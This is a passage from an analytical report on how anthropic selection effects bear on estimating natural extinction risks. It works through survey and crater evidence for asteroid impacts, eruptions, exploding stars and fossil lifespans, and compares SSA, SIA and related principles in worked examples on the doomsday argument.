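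In the second model, the event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. The third requires several events in sequence. Both behave like the first unless the chance of observers rises very steeply or the sequence has very many steps. To make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, the third model needs about 16 steps. Observers would then have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing in the first 10,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that estimate far too confident.

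The fourth model is the extreme case, in which observers cannot appear until a fixed time has passed, so only the years after then count as evidence. If the fixed time is 190,000 years, the record shrinks to 10,000 years and the one-in-a-million limit loosens to about 1 in 700 per year. If it is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 at every rate, so the correction leaves no information about the rate.

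Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species has only about 2 chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years. To explain our record by that much luck, one must also think it even less likely that some species would develop science early. They add that symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, a fixed timetable for the whole species looks implausible. However, making art and stone blades takes far less knowledge than dating fossils.

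### Thomas's objections

Thomas argues that the correction is a mistake in all four models, for the same two reasons he gives against Tegmark and Bostrom. First, lasting long enough to produce observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and the correction takes it for granted. Second, we know more than that observers appeared at some point before extinction. We know that they have appeared by now. Let F be the probability that observers appear within 200,000 years if the species lasts that long. The likelihood of everything we know is

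F × e^(−μt).

F doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels, and we recover the original limits exactly. This holds even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear. F is then 1, and a higher extinction rate still makes the species less likely to last long enough to produce them.

He also questions whether a human observer will "necessarily" find a long past. If our species did need a long time to develop science, that is a fact about biology and history that people had to discover, and it adds to the evidence that our ancestors survived for a long time. As with eruptions, he thinks humans should draw the same conclusion as a Martian who studied Earth.

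His first objection persuades only people who count survival as evidence, but the second should concern everyone. Suppose an assessor still assumes that observers appear before extinction, but now also counts as evidence that they appeared within 200,000 years. In the single-event model, with an extremely long average wait, the likelihood becomes proportional to μ × e^(−μt). The best-supported rate is then 1 in 200,000 per year instead of zero, because early observers are more typical when extinction comes quickly. The upper limits still change by a factor of about two at most. A rate of 1 in 41,000 per year is ten times less supported than the best one, and a rate of 1 in 11,000 is a million times less supported. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is small therefore still holds, at least in their simplest model.

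None of the authors Thomas criticises appears to have published a reply, although he thanks Ord for comments on the paper. The most direct challenge came from Will Howard in an online discussion of the paper. Howard imagined a player who draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and dies if he draws a red ball. After many safe draws, the player must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. Anyone who reaches this choice has seen no red balls, so if he updates on his survival he will always draw again, whatever the jar contains. Howard thought this predictable result made the update irrational, but he withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that the update gave the best strategy. Players with dangerous jars do choose wrongly if they reach the final choice, but far more of the players who reach it have safe jars.

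### Choosing a limit

An assessor can report Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for a sterilising event such as vacuum decay without deciding whether our survival is evidence. Counting survival as evidence gives a stricter limit, so theirs still holds. If she takes survival for granted, Earth's formation date still supports their limit, unless she adopts the very narrow reference class tied to the age of the universe. At 95% confidence, their limit allows a risk of 1 in 25 million over the next century, compared with 1 in 45 million if survival counts as evidence. Few decisions could depend on that difference or on errors in the planet-formation model.

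Whether the two views agree on a limit for human extinction from natural causes depends on how observers appear. If observers could have appeared early, the one-in-a-million limit is between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 11,000 per year on either view. But an assessor who takes survival for granted gets no useful limit from the age of our species if she also thinks that observers always need about 200,000 years to appear, or if her reference class contains only observers whose species are as old as ours. She would then have to rely on evidence from outside our own history, such as how long other species have lasted.

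## Using evidence that does not depend on our own survival

If an asteroid had wiped out humanity ten thousand years ago, the other asteroids near Earth would still be in orbit. An assessor who estimates the impact rate by counting them doesn't have to decide how much weight to give our survival as evidence.

Ćirković and colleagues limit their claim to hazards that could have ended our lineage, are still quite uncertain, and are known mainly from traces on Earth. Better data can remove the last two conditions, but not the first. For each hazard, Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the traces from the causes, and they consider only the causes a sound basis for prediction. Impacts leave craters and shocked glass, and their causes are asteroids and comets that cross Earth's orbit. Eruptions leave ash and collapsed craters, and their causes are volcanic hot spots. Exploding stars leave chemical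 anomalies in rock and ice, and the causes to look for are stars near the Sun that are about to explode.

Before she replaces a survival-based estimate with other data, the assessor should ask:

1. Could a catastrophe that killed us have erased the data?
2. Does the evidence transfer to Earth and to humans?
3. Does the hypothesis about the rate also change how many observers exist elsewhere?

The question about transfer matters because Earth may not be typical. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* gives the example of Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star. It seems to be about twice as old as the Sun but may have ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it. An Earth-like planet there would probably suffer far more impacts than ours.

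Suppose life like ours begins on ten planets, including Earth, and that gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful cosmic explosions) are initially as likely to be common as rare. If bursts are rare, all ten planets end up with the same number of observers. If they are common, only one planet, picked at random, ends up with that number, and the rest have none. Earth's survival is ten times as probable if bursts are rare, so SIA, FNC and ordinary updating give odds of 10 to 1 for rare bursts. SSA with all observers in the reference class gives even odds, because rare bursts also mean ten times as many observers we could have been.

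Astronomers then count bursts in distant galaxies, and the count they get is 1,000 times as probable if bursts are common. The odds that bursts are common become 100 to 1 under the first three principles and 1,000 to 1 under SSA. More data will leave the factor of ten between these odds unchanged, but can make it unimportant by moving both in the same direction.

The same problem can affect an onlooker on Mars who was never in danger. As in the doomsday argument, learning which person you are is evidence for worlds with fewer people. Thomas points out that if a coin toss decides the size of the world, you can match your belief to the coin's known chance before or after you learn who you are, but not both. Under SSA, your belief matches the chance before you learn this, while Thomas matches it afterwards.

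### From an asteroid survey to a yearly rate

Asteroids are the hazard with the best independent evidence. The European Space Agency NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) lists 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 larger than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 more remain to be found.

To estimate a rate from a catalogue, the assessor first needs to know how many asteroids the telescopes missed. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) started from more than 15,000 asteroids that the Catalina Sky Survey detected between 2013 and 2022. They simulated asteroids on every kind of orbit and calculated what share the survey would have detected. If it would detect a quarter of the asteroids of some kind, each one in the catalogue represents four. They then converted brightness into size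 using infrared data on 428 asteroids, because a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small shiny one. They estimated a total of 830 ± 60 asteroids over a kilometre wide.

NASA's count of 874 is already above the middle of that range, probably because size estimates depend on how reflective an asteroid is and on brightness figures that astronomers keep revising. Such revisions removed 49 objects from one count of large asteroids within five months.

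The next step is to multiply the number of asteroids by the chance that each one hits Earth. That chance is between 0.0015 and 0.0021 per million years for asteroids somewhat larger and smaller than a kilometre. With a value of 0.0019,

830 × 0.0019 ≈ 1.6 impacts per million years.

The full calculation, in which the chance varies with size, gives 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years, or one every 570,000 to 660,000 years. The yearly rate is about 1.6 in a million.

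This evidence does well on all three questions. Our extinction would not have removed the asteroids, they are the ones that threaten Earth, and their number does not affect observers in other planetary systems. The remaining errors are ordinary. For asteroids over ten metres, the model predicts an impact about every 40 years, but records of fireballs in the atmosphere suggest one every ten years. Nesvorný and colleagues think they may have assumed that small asteroids are more reflective than they are.

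The long-run rate, about 1 in 6,000 per century, also overstates the near-term risk. Astronomers can calculate where the asteroids in their catalogues are going. If none of NASA's 874 will hit Earth in the next hundred years, only the 50 or so undiscovered ones could, and the chance falls to about 1 in 115,000.

### Checking the survey against craters

A one-kilometre asteroid makes a crater about 20 kilometres wide on the Moon, where erosion is far weaker than on Earth. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought that lunar craters could not yet provide a fair sample of impacts, because nobody could date large numbers of them precisely and most of the large ones come from the Late Heavy Bombardment, an exceptionally violent period about 4.0 to 3.8 billion years ago. Including those craters would badly distort any estimate of the impact rate in normal times.

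Crater dating has since improved. Large impacts throw up boulders that crumble over time, so rockier craters tend to be younger. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (2026) reports a comparison of lunar craters dated this way with 38 dated craters on Earth, all at least 20 kilometres wide and at most 650 million years old. The comparison suggests that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 4.7. An assessor can now exclude the Late Heavy Bombardment by using only young craters, but she still has to choose the period carefully. If the rise has lasted, an average over the past billion years would understate today's rate by a factor of about 1.8.

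*The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) cites a crater-based rate of (1.3 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁷ per year for kilometre-sized bodies hitting the Moon. Earth's cross-section is about 13.4 times the Moon's, which implies 1.7 impacts per million years on Earth. Nesvorný and colleagues use a ratio of 20, which would raise the figure to 2.6.

Earth's own craters give a slightly higher rate. *Estimates of Impact Flux* includes a calculation of one 20-kilometre crater every 350,000 years, or 2.9 per million years. The raw count of 38 dated craters amounts to only one every 17 million years.

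| Evidence | Impacts on Earth by bodies of about 1 km or more, per million years |
|---|---|
| Survey of near-Earth asteroids | 1.5–1.7 |
| Lunar craters, scaled up to Earth | 1.7–2.6 |
| Published rate for 20 km craters on Earth | 2.9 |
| Dated craters on Earth, uncorrected | 0.06 |

The first three figures agree to within a factor of two, which is good given how different the methods' sources of error are. Geology can explain why the last figure is so low. According to *The inner solar system cratering record and the evolution of impactor populations* (2014), seafloor spreading has destroyed about 60% of Earth's surface in the past 200 million years, and almost all confirmed craters are on old, stable parts of the continents. *Giant comets and mass extinctions of life* (2015) estimates that we have identified only about 15% of the craters over 20 kilometres wide from the past 500 million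 years.

If that 15% describes land alone, and land covers about 30% of the planet, the 38 dated craters imply about 840 impacts in 650 million years. The survey rate implies about 1,000, or about 700 if impacts were rarer before 290 million years ago. These estimates are close partly by luck, because researchers disagree about how to correct for missing craters. *Giant comets and mass extinctions of life* attributes the loss of old craters to erosion, sedimentation and the recycling of the crust, whereas the lunar comparison suggests that large craters between 290 and 650 million years old are scarce because fewer formed. Correcting fully for both the loss of craters and a lower impact rate would count part of the shortage twice.

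### Impacts that could kill everyone

A one-kilometre impact would probably leave survivors, so the anthropic shadow should hardly affect the record of such impacts. Ćirković and colleagues suggested that craters might be used to test for this bias, but the test would have to use larger impacts. If impacts of some size would usually have ended the line of descent that led to us, Earth's record should contain fewer of them than surveys lead us to expect.

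Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, predict 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by asteroids over five kilometres wide, or one every 31 to 62 million years. Such asteroids make craters roughly 100 kilometres wide. *Estimates of Impact Flux* gives crater-based estimates of one crater that size every 14 or 26 million years. The crater-based rates are therefore higher than the predicted rate, whereas an anthropic shadow would make them lower. This is a weak test, because the relation between asteroid size and crater size is uncertain and few craters this large are known. A shortage of craters would not have settled the main dispute either, because Thomas also expects survivors to find too few catastrophes when the true rate is high.

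Surveys are less reliable for asteroids over ten kilometres, which Ćirković and colleagues list among the threats to human existence, because there are so few to count. Earlier researchers assumed that five were near Earth, gave each the same impact rate as a small asteroid, about 1.5 per billion years, and estimated a total of about seven impacts per billion years. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, found that only two of the five, Eros and Ganymed, belonged in the count. They simulated how large asteroids escape from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. In their model, an average of 1.1 are near Earth, each with an impact rate of about 0.7 per billion years, for a total of 0.8 ± 0.3 impacts per billion years.

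The 2021 model, which leaves out comets, raised this to between 2 and 4 impacts per billion years. At three, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 3 million, about four times the 2017 figure. Ćirković and colleagues also mention a faint possibility that telescopes have missed a population of large, dark objects whose only visible traces are craters.

### Volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists have no equivalent of an asteroid survey. Volcanic hot spots would exist even if humanity had died out, but nobody can yet calculate the rate of giant eruptions from them. The best substitute is to count eruptions too small to have threatened our species and extrapolate to larger ones. We would have been here to count these smaller eruptions however often they happened, and the evidence comes from Earth itself. The eruption rate on Earth also has little effect on the number of observers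 elsewhere, unless it depends on something that all rocky planets share.

The extrapolation is the weak point. Suppose each tenfold increase in size makes eruptions five to ten times rarer. An eruption a hundred times larger than the biggest well-counted ones is then 25 to 100 times rarer, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. For one a thousand times larger, the factor is eight. The largest eruptions may also not follow the trend, because only so much magma can collect in one place.

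Ćirković and colleagues raise two objections to extrapolating from small impacts, and both apply equally to eruptions. We don't know which past events would have stopped observers from evolving, so it is unclear where the extrapolation should start. A size distribution also averages over time, which can hide changes in the rate.

Super-eruptions throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, and published estimates of the average interval between them range from about 17,000 years to several hundred thousand. If nine such eruptions in ten would leave survivors, correcting for the anthropic shadow would raise the estimated rate by at most 11%. Better dating of ash layers would improve the estimate far more than settling the anthropic dispute.

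### Exploding stars

Astronomers estimate the rate of supernovae in the Milky Way partly by counting them in similar galaxies, and they usually get about two or three per century. If a supernova is dangerous within 10 parsecs (about 33 light years), and the Milky Way is a disc 100,000 light years wide and 1,000 thick, the danger zone around Earth fills about 2 parts in 100 million of the disc. Two supernovae per century, spread evenly through the disc, would put one inside that zone about once every 2.6 billion years. The real rate could be several times higher during some periods, because the massive stars that explode are concentrated in the spiral arms.

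Gamma-ray bursts are harder to assess. All the bursts detected by the time Ćirković and colleagues wrote came from outside the Milky Way, so we have to estimate our galaxy's rate from other galaxies. That evidence doesn't depend on our survival, because a burst that sterilised Earth would have left those galaxies unchanged. But long bursts are more common in galaxies with few heavy elements, and the Milky Way has many, so a simple average over other galaxies may overstate our risk.

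*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* says the measured rates of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are free of selection effects. The 2010 paper, which Bostrom also co-wrote, says only that evidence from other galaxies decreases the bias. The more cautious wording is better because supernovae and gamma-ray bursts threaten planets everywhere. A higher rate of them means fewer observers in the universe, so SSA and SIA can disagree as they did in the example with ten planets.

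### Other species

Fossils of other mammals provide a check on the total natural risk, including hazards nobody has identified. Mammal species last roughly a million years on average, though estimates vary severalfold. This implies an extinction rate of about one in a million per year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of our species. The number of observers elsewhere doesn't depend on how long mammal species last on Earth.

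The fossils are only partly independent of our survival. A disease that killed every human would have left the bones of other mammals in the ground. But an impact that killed all large animals would have killed our ancestors too, so we would not be here to study the fossils. The lifespans of mammal species are therefore better evidence about hazards that strike one species at a time than about impacts and giant eruptions.

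Our extinct relatives are more similar to us but create new problems. *Homo erectus* lasted for well over a million years, but if we descend from it, it could not have died out before our line began. Neanderthals were a separate branch and lasted a few hundred thousand years, but modern humans may have helped to end them, so their fate may not reflect natural risk alone. Fossil lifespans can also make extinction look too common, because a species that gradually evolves into another appears to end even though its line continues. Living humans are probably safer than either relative from most natural hazards, since we live on every continent and store food.

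### The Moon and dense stars

Reviews of collider safety draw evidence from objects that cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so heavy nuclei from space hit heavy nuclei in its surface directly, much as they do in a heavy-ion collider. But whatever a cosmic ray creates will usually be moving fast enough to pass through the Moon, whereas a collider could create something slow enough to stay inside Earth. White dwarfs and neutron stars help with this problem because they are dense enough to stop much faster particles.

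The feared products include microscopic black holes and strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touch. Tegmark and Bostrom note that neither has destroyed any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. A destroyed planet's gravity would still pull on the others, so we would know it had existed. The seven planets other than Earth have survived for a combined 32 billion years. If they all face the same rate, the 5% limit is 3 divided by 32 billion, or one event per planet every 11 billion years.

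This limit may not hold if the collapse of Mars would have sent out particles that destroyed Earth, because we could then only ever have found Mars intact. Planets around other stars help to address this problem. Some of them block part of their star's light, which shows they are intact, since a collapsed planet would be too small to do so. Stars more than 10 billion years old help further, because they would capture such particles more readily than planets. Astronomers must still compare the number of old stars with the number that should have formed, since a collapsed star could be missing from their catalogues.

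This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, which spreads at almost the speed of light. We would see the Moon or a distant star destroyed only when we were destroyed too, so their survival gives us no more evidence than our own does. If destruction spread more slowly, we would see growing dark spheres in the sky through telescopes. The rate of each of these disasters depends on laws of physics that hold everywhere, so it also affects how many observers there are in the universe.

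### Direct physical calculation

Scientists can sometimes calculate a rate without counting past catastrophes. One example is the chance that a passing star will pull Earth out of its orbit. The rate is the number of stars per unit volume, multiplied by the area of the target and the stars' speed relative to the Sun. There is about one star per ten cubic parsecs near the Sun, and a typical relative speed is 40 kilometres per second. If a star has to come within ten times the distance between Earth and the Sun, the rate is about 3 in 100 trillion per year. Ćirković and colleagues accept estimates of this kind, for black holes as well as stars, as almost unaffected by the bias they describe, because our knowledge of the Sun's neighbourhood doesn't come from Earth's history.

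A calculation is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Unlike gravity between stars, the physics of vacuum decay is not well understood, and the chance of an error in the theory may be much larger than the risk the theory predicts. Suppose a calculation such as Strumia's implies a negligible rate of vacuum decay but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a false theory. If the theory is false, the assessor can still use the limit from Earth's formation date, about one event every 2.5 billion years. Her overall rate is then at most about 4 in 10 trillion per year, nearly all of it from the possibility that the theory is wrong.

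## Measuring how far the principles still disagree

The four principles give an assessor the same odds when every history that fits her evidence contains the same total number of observers. She can rarely be sure the totals match, because she doesn't know how many people will be born in the future or how many observers live on other planets. When the totals differ, SSA gives different odds from the other three principles. The size of the gap depends on who is in the reference class and how much longer humanity might last.

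### Small worlds

Suppose a world lasts for at most three years and has one observer in each year. The chance of extinction at the end of each of the first two years is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two rates are equally probable beforehand. You find that you live in the second year.

The world had a 1/2 chance of getting this far at the high rate and a 9/10 chance at the low rate. SIA, FNC and ordinary updating therefore give the high rate a probability of 5/14, or 0.36. Under SSA, you also have to consider whether there will be a third year, because you are one of two observers if the world ends now and one of three if it doesn't. The chance that a random observer lives in the second year is

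1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.208 at the high rate, and

0.09 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.315 at the low rate.

The high rate then has a probability of 0.40. The same calculation for the other years gives:

| Year you live in | High rate under SSA | High rate under SIA, FNC and ordinary updating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the first year, before anything has happened, the high rate is already more probable under SSA than under the other principles. This is a small doomsday argument, and its effect fades as the number of observers becomes clear. By the third year, the total is known and the principles agree, so the probability of the high rate has fallen further under SSA than under the others. If survival were not evidence about the rate, as some defenders of the anthropic shadow hold, that probability would stay at 0.50 throughout.

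Other planets can also leave the total number of observers uncertain. Suppose there are two planets, each with one observer in a first period and another in a second period if the planet survives. The chance of extinction between the periods is equally likely to be 1/2 on both planets or 1/10 on both. You live in the second period, so your planet survived, and the total is four observers if the other planet also survived and three if it didn't. The probability that the extinction chance is 1/2 is then 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under the other principles.

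The gap appears only because the two planets share one catastrophe rate, so a high rate on yours also means fewer observers on the other. If each planet's rate were settled separately, you could learn nothing about yours from the number of observers on the other, and SSA would also give 0.357. Neal makes a similar point about intelligent species. Under SSA, finding yourself early in your species' history gives you further reason for pessimism only if you are unsure how long such species typically last. A large population elsewhere that exists whatever happens also shrinks the gap, as it did on the eve of the Cold War.

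### A hundred planets

The gap is bigger in a larger example. Suppose a hundred planets each go through a Cold War. If a planet's people survive, as many people live there after the war as before it. Either the danger is high everywhere and the people of 99 planets die out, or it is low everywhere and the people of 10 planets do. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and you live after your planet's Cold War.

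SIA and FNC give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of low danger, because 90 planets have survivors if the danger is low and only one does if the danger is high. Ordinary updating gives the same odds if your planet was as likely as any other to be lost. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, survivors make up 90/190 of the class if the danger is low and 1/101 if it is high, so the odds are about 48 to 1. A time-indexed reference class here contains only people living after a Cold War, so every member is a survivor under both hypotheses. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1, and the anthropic shadow applies in full.

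Even with this class, the shadow depends on the number of planets. If the planets' fates are independent, with a 99% or a 10% chance of extinction on each, the odds for low danger are:

| Number of planets | SIA, FNC and ordinary updating | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, time-indexed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 10 | 90 to 1 | 52 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
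| 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With a single planet, a high danger would probably leave nobody in the time-indexed class, so the existence of a survivor is strong evidence that the danger is low. With a thousand planets, somebody almost certainly survives whether the danger is high or low, so the existence of a survivor is only weak evidence.

The planets must also be equally dangerous. If half of them are dangerous and half are safe, 90 out of every 91 survivors live on safe planets, so even the time-indexed class gives odds of 90 to 1 in favor of safety. The full shadow is therefore most plausible for hazards that depend on universal laws, such as vacuum decay, and less plausible for supervolcanoes, because planets may differ in their geology.

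Nobody seems to have argued that a time-indexed class is the right one for estimating catastrophe rates. Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes, and Crisford, who identified the class as a way to rescue their conclusion, found it arbitrary. Bostrom has come closest to defending something like it. According to Neal, Bostrom holds that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, because her reference class changes when she learns the day. Neal considers such narrow classes untenable.

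His test with paired observers shows why. Suppose each of the hundred planets has a watcher on its moon who is safe from the war. A watcher whose class contains only watchers sees that the planet below has survived. Survival had a 90 in 100 chance if the danger was low and a 1 in 100 chance if it was high, so he favours low danger by 90 to 1. A survivor on the planet, using her time-indexed class, stays at even odds. The two will still disagree even if they share everything they know. If they both use a class containing all the survivors and all the watchers, both get odds of 48 to 1 for low danger.

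A time-indexed reference class also removes the doomsday argument, so no one can use SSA with the same class to argue for both a hidden high catastrophe rate and an early end to humanity.

### Long human futures

Future people could vastly outnumber everyone born so far, so including them might overturn the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's 200,000-year record. The following calculation, which is new to this report, tests that possibility. It assumes that only humans are in the reference class, that the same number are born each year for as long as humanity lasts, that the yearly risk of extinction never changes, and that the assessor knows how long humanity has existed.

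If humanity lasts T years in total, the people alive in any given year are a share of everyone proportional to 1/T. At an extinction rate of m per year, the probability density for an end at time T is m × e^(−mT). Averaging 1/T over every end later than the present time, t, gives a likelihood proportional to

m × E₁(mt),

where E₁(x) is the exponential integral, the area under the curve e^(−u)/u from u = x to infinity. The other three principles give the ordinary likelihood, e^(−mt). The table compares the support for several rates after 200,000 years, with the support for 1 in 100 million set to 1:

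| Yearly extinction rate | SIA, FNC and ordinary updating | SSA, all humans in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.98 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.82 | 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.14 | 8.7 |
| 7 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 14,000 |

The principles disagree about which of the lower rates is best supported. Ordinary updating favours 1 in 100 million over 1 in 100,000 by about 7 to 1, whereas SSA favours 1 in 100,000 by about 9 to 1. But a rate of 7 in 100,000 is still very poorly supported under SSA. The figure of 14,000 understates the case against it, because that figure comes from a comparison with 1 in 100 million, which is also poorly supported under SSA. The best-supported rate under SSA is about 1 in 460,000, which has roughly 360,000 times as much support as 7 in 100,000.

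The one-in-a-million limit is about 1 in 13,000 per year when measured against that best rate, compared with 1 in 14,000 under ordinary updating. The one-in-ten limit is about 1 in 60,000, compared with 1 in 87,000. An assessor who wants only an upper limit can therefore largely ignore the dispute.

The disagreement has a moderate effect on an assessor's estimate, but she can't ignore it. With the same prior as before, which treats every factor of ten as equally probable, her average rate rises from about 1 in 1.1 million under ordinary updating to 1 in 395,000 under SSA.

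Constant births are the least realistic assumption. By common estimates, about 110 billion people have been born so far, compared with 60 billion in Olum's example. About 130 million are born each year, so at the present pace the next 110 billion births would take less than 900 years. With these figures, SSA favours 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 million by about 52 to 1, and disfavours 7 in 100,000 by only about 780 to 1. The average rate rises to about 1 in 240,000, nearly five times the ordinary estimate.

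A still larger future population would shift the odds further, but only up to a limit. Let h(s) be the share of all humans who would have the assessor's evidence if humanity ended s years from now. For a catastrophe rate m, SSA multiplies the ordinary likelihood by m times the area under the curve e^(−ms) × h(s). That area shrinks as m rises, whatever the shape of h, so SSA can multiply the odds on the higher of two rates by at most the ratio between them. A rate of 7 in 100,000 is 7,000 times as high as 1 in 100 million, so the ordinary odds of 1.2 million to 1 against the higher rate can't fall below about 170 to 1, even if our descendants would fill the galaxy. This limit holds only if both rates are constant and the population follows the same path under both for as long as humanity lasts.

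### Forecasts that exceed the known risk

The doomsday argument looks much weaker in these figures than it usually does because they concern the rate of extinction, not the probability that extinction will happen soon. Under ordinary updating, someone who knows the yearly rate uses it as her forecast for next year, but under SSA her forecast can be far higher.

Suppose she knows the rate is exactly 1 in 100 million per year. With constant births over 200,000 years, SSA gives a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million that humanity will end next year, which is 88 times the known rate. With the more realistic birth figures, it gives about 1 in 9,400 for next year and about 1% for the next century, although she knows the objective chance over that century is one in a million. A history that ends soon contains few people, so SSA gives it a large weight however small its chance was.

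This effect has no useful upper limit. In Olum's example, SSA cuts the odds of a long future by a factor of a thousand. Neal points out that the factor would be far greater if humanity might settle ten billion stars with ten billion people around each.

Neal thinks the size of the effect also depends on things that should have no bearing on it. If archaeologists discovered that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, our place in the birth order would be later than we thought, and the odds of colonising the galaxy would roughly double. If we applied SSA to intellectual communities instead of individuals, the argument would reverse. There were many separate communities in the past, there is one now, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A future in which humanity stays connected and spreads through the galaxy would contain fewer communities, so it would become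 more probable.

The same reasoning applies to location in space. In one of Neal's examples, a villager in the Himalayas knows that her village of 100 people is the highest in the world. She thinks the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, she should favour the smaller figure by about a thousand to one, only because so few people live as high up as she does.

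### Ways out of the doomsday argument

In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021), the philosopher who also wrote the paper against the anthropic shadow, tries to restore the link between chances and forecasts. Suppose humanity has an even chance of dying out after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under SSA, this multiplies the odds on early extinction by a million. Thomas argues that you should still give early extinction its known chance of 1/2.

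The difficulty is saying when beliefs should match known chances. Thomas argues that they should when your evidence picks out at most one person and one time in each world you consider possible, as it ordinarily does when you toss a coin. Before you learn your birth rank, you could be any of a vast number of people, so the chance fixes your belief only after you learn it.

The drawback is that, before learning your rank, you should have been a million times as confident in the larger future as in the smaller one. Thomas doesn't find this worrying, because someone in that position would know almost nothing about who or when they were, and we have no firm intuitions about what such a person should believe. A defender of SSA could answer that knowing your birth rank is special evidence that overrides the chance, as the philosopher David Lewis said of Sleeping Beauty once she learns it is Monday.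 Thomas thinks it would be hard to justify that exception independently. His doubt is reasonable, because Beauty's evidence on Monday looks much like her evidence on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 1/2.

This argument helps a risk assessor more with forecasting from a known rate than with estimating an unknown one. If she knows the rate, she should use it as her forecast. But no known chance determined whether the rate would be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million, so she still needs a prior. Thomas suggests that when people judge two scientific theories equally plausible, they usually take their own place in the world for granted. If her prior works like that, learning when she lives gives her no further reason to prefer the higher rate. But if the prior is meant for someone who has no idea who or when they are, the doomsday argument can apply again. Thomas's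 reading of the prior is sensible, but he doesn't prove that it is the only one.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein, 2024) argues that only SIA avoids the doomsday argument. In one example, a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Otherwise, humanity will probably have a very long future. If the short future contains 100 billion people and the long one contains 100 quadrillion, SSA gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 that the number will be 47. Adelstein finds it absurd that the consequences of a random draw should affect our beliefs about its result.

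Bostrom has accepted similar results because, he argues, probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Ćirković suggests that we should instead expect such circumstances not to arise. Neither reply helps much with the device. The complaint is that the forecast is unreasonable given what people know, whether or not it turns out to be wrong, and a machine that picks a number between 1 and 50 is not very unusual.

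Adelstein's case against the alternatives begins with an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human. He thinks the first human is equally likely to have billions of descendants or none. A voice then tells him that he is the first. He was certain to be first if there is only one person and very unlikely to be if there are billions, so this is evidence that he will have no descendants. He can end up at even odds only if he favoured the larger population beforehand, as SIA requires. Adelstein thinks that leaving future people out of the reference class doesn't help, because it ignores evidence that one hypothesis predicted better than the other.

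The philosopher David Builes has suggested staying at even odds before and after the voice. Adelstein answers that this breaks the rules of probability. If Adam had learned that he was not the first, he would have become certain that the population was large. If learning that he is first changes nothing, then he could have known in advance that the answer could only raise his confidence in a large population or leave it unchanged.

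The argument is sound for anyone who assigns probabilities before knowing who they are, but it doesn't show that SIA is the only escape in practice. FNC gives the same answer as SIA when duplicates are improbable. Thomas also escapes, though when the chances are known, the argument from chances implies the same preference for populous worlds as SIA. Ordinary updating doesn't involve Adam's state of ignorance. Adelstein would say that this leaves a question unanswered, but a risk assessor who has always known roughly when she lives may not need to answer it.

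SIA also has implausible results of its own, since it supports the existence of every possible person. Adelstein accepts this and points out that SSA leads to clashes with science too. If archaeologists found good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, someone using SSA would have to doubt it, because so large a past would make it surprising to be born this late. (SIA may also support a separate, gloomy argument from the absence of visible aliens.)

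Simpson denies that SIA cancels the doomsday argument. In his model, observers are balls and civilisations are urns. He fixes the total number of balls and asks how they are divided among the urns. If civilisations are small, there must be more of them, so more observers have any given early birth rank. SIA then favours small civilisations, just as SSA does.

How strongly SIA favours small civilisations depends on what is held fixed. Suppose civilisations contain either 200 billion people each or 200 trillion each. If the universe has the same total population in both cases, there are a thousand times as many civilisations in the small case, and SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1. If the number of civilisations is the same in both cases, SIA gives even odds. The second assumption is more natural for catastrophe rates, because the number of civilisations that begin depends on astronomy and biology,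 and later catastrophes can't change how many have already begun. An assessor who uses SIA therefore has little reason to raise her estimate in response to Simpson's annual risk of 0.2%.

### Universes large enough to contain duplicates

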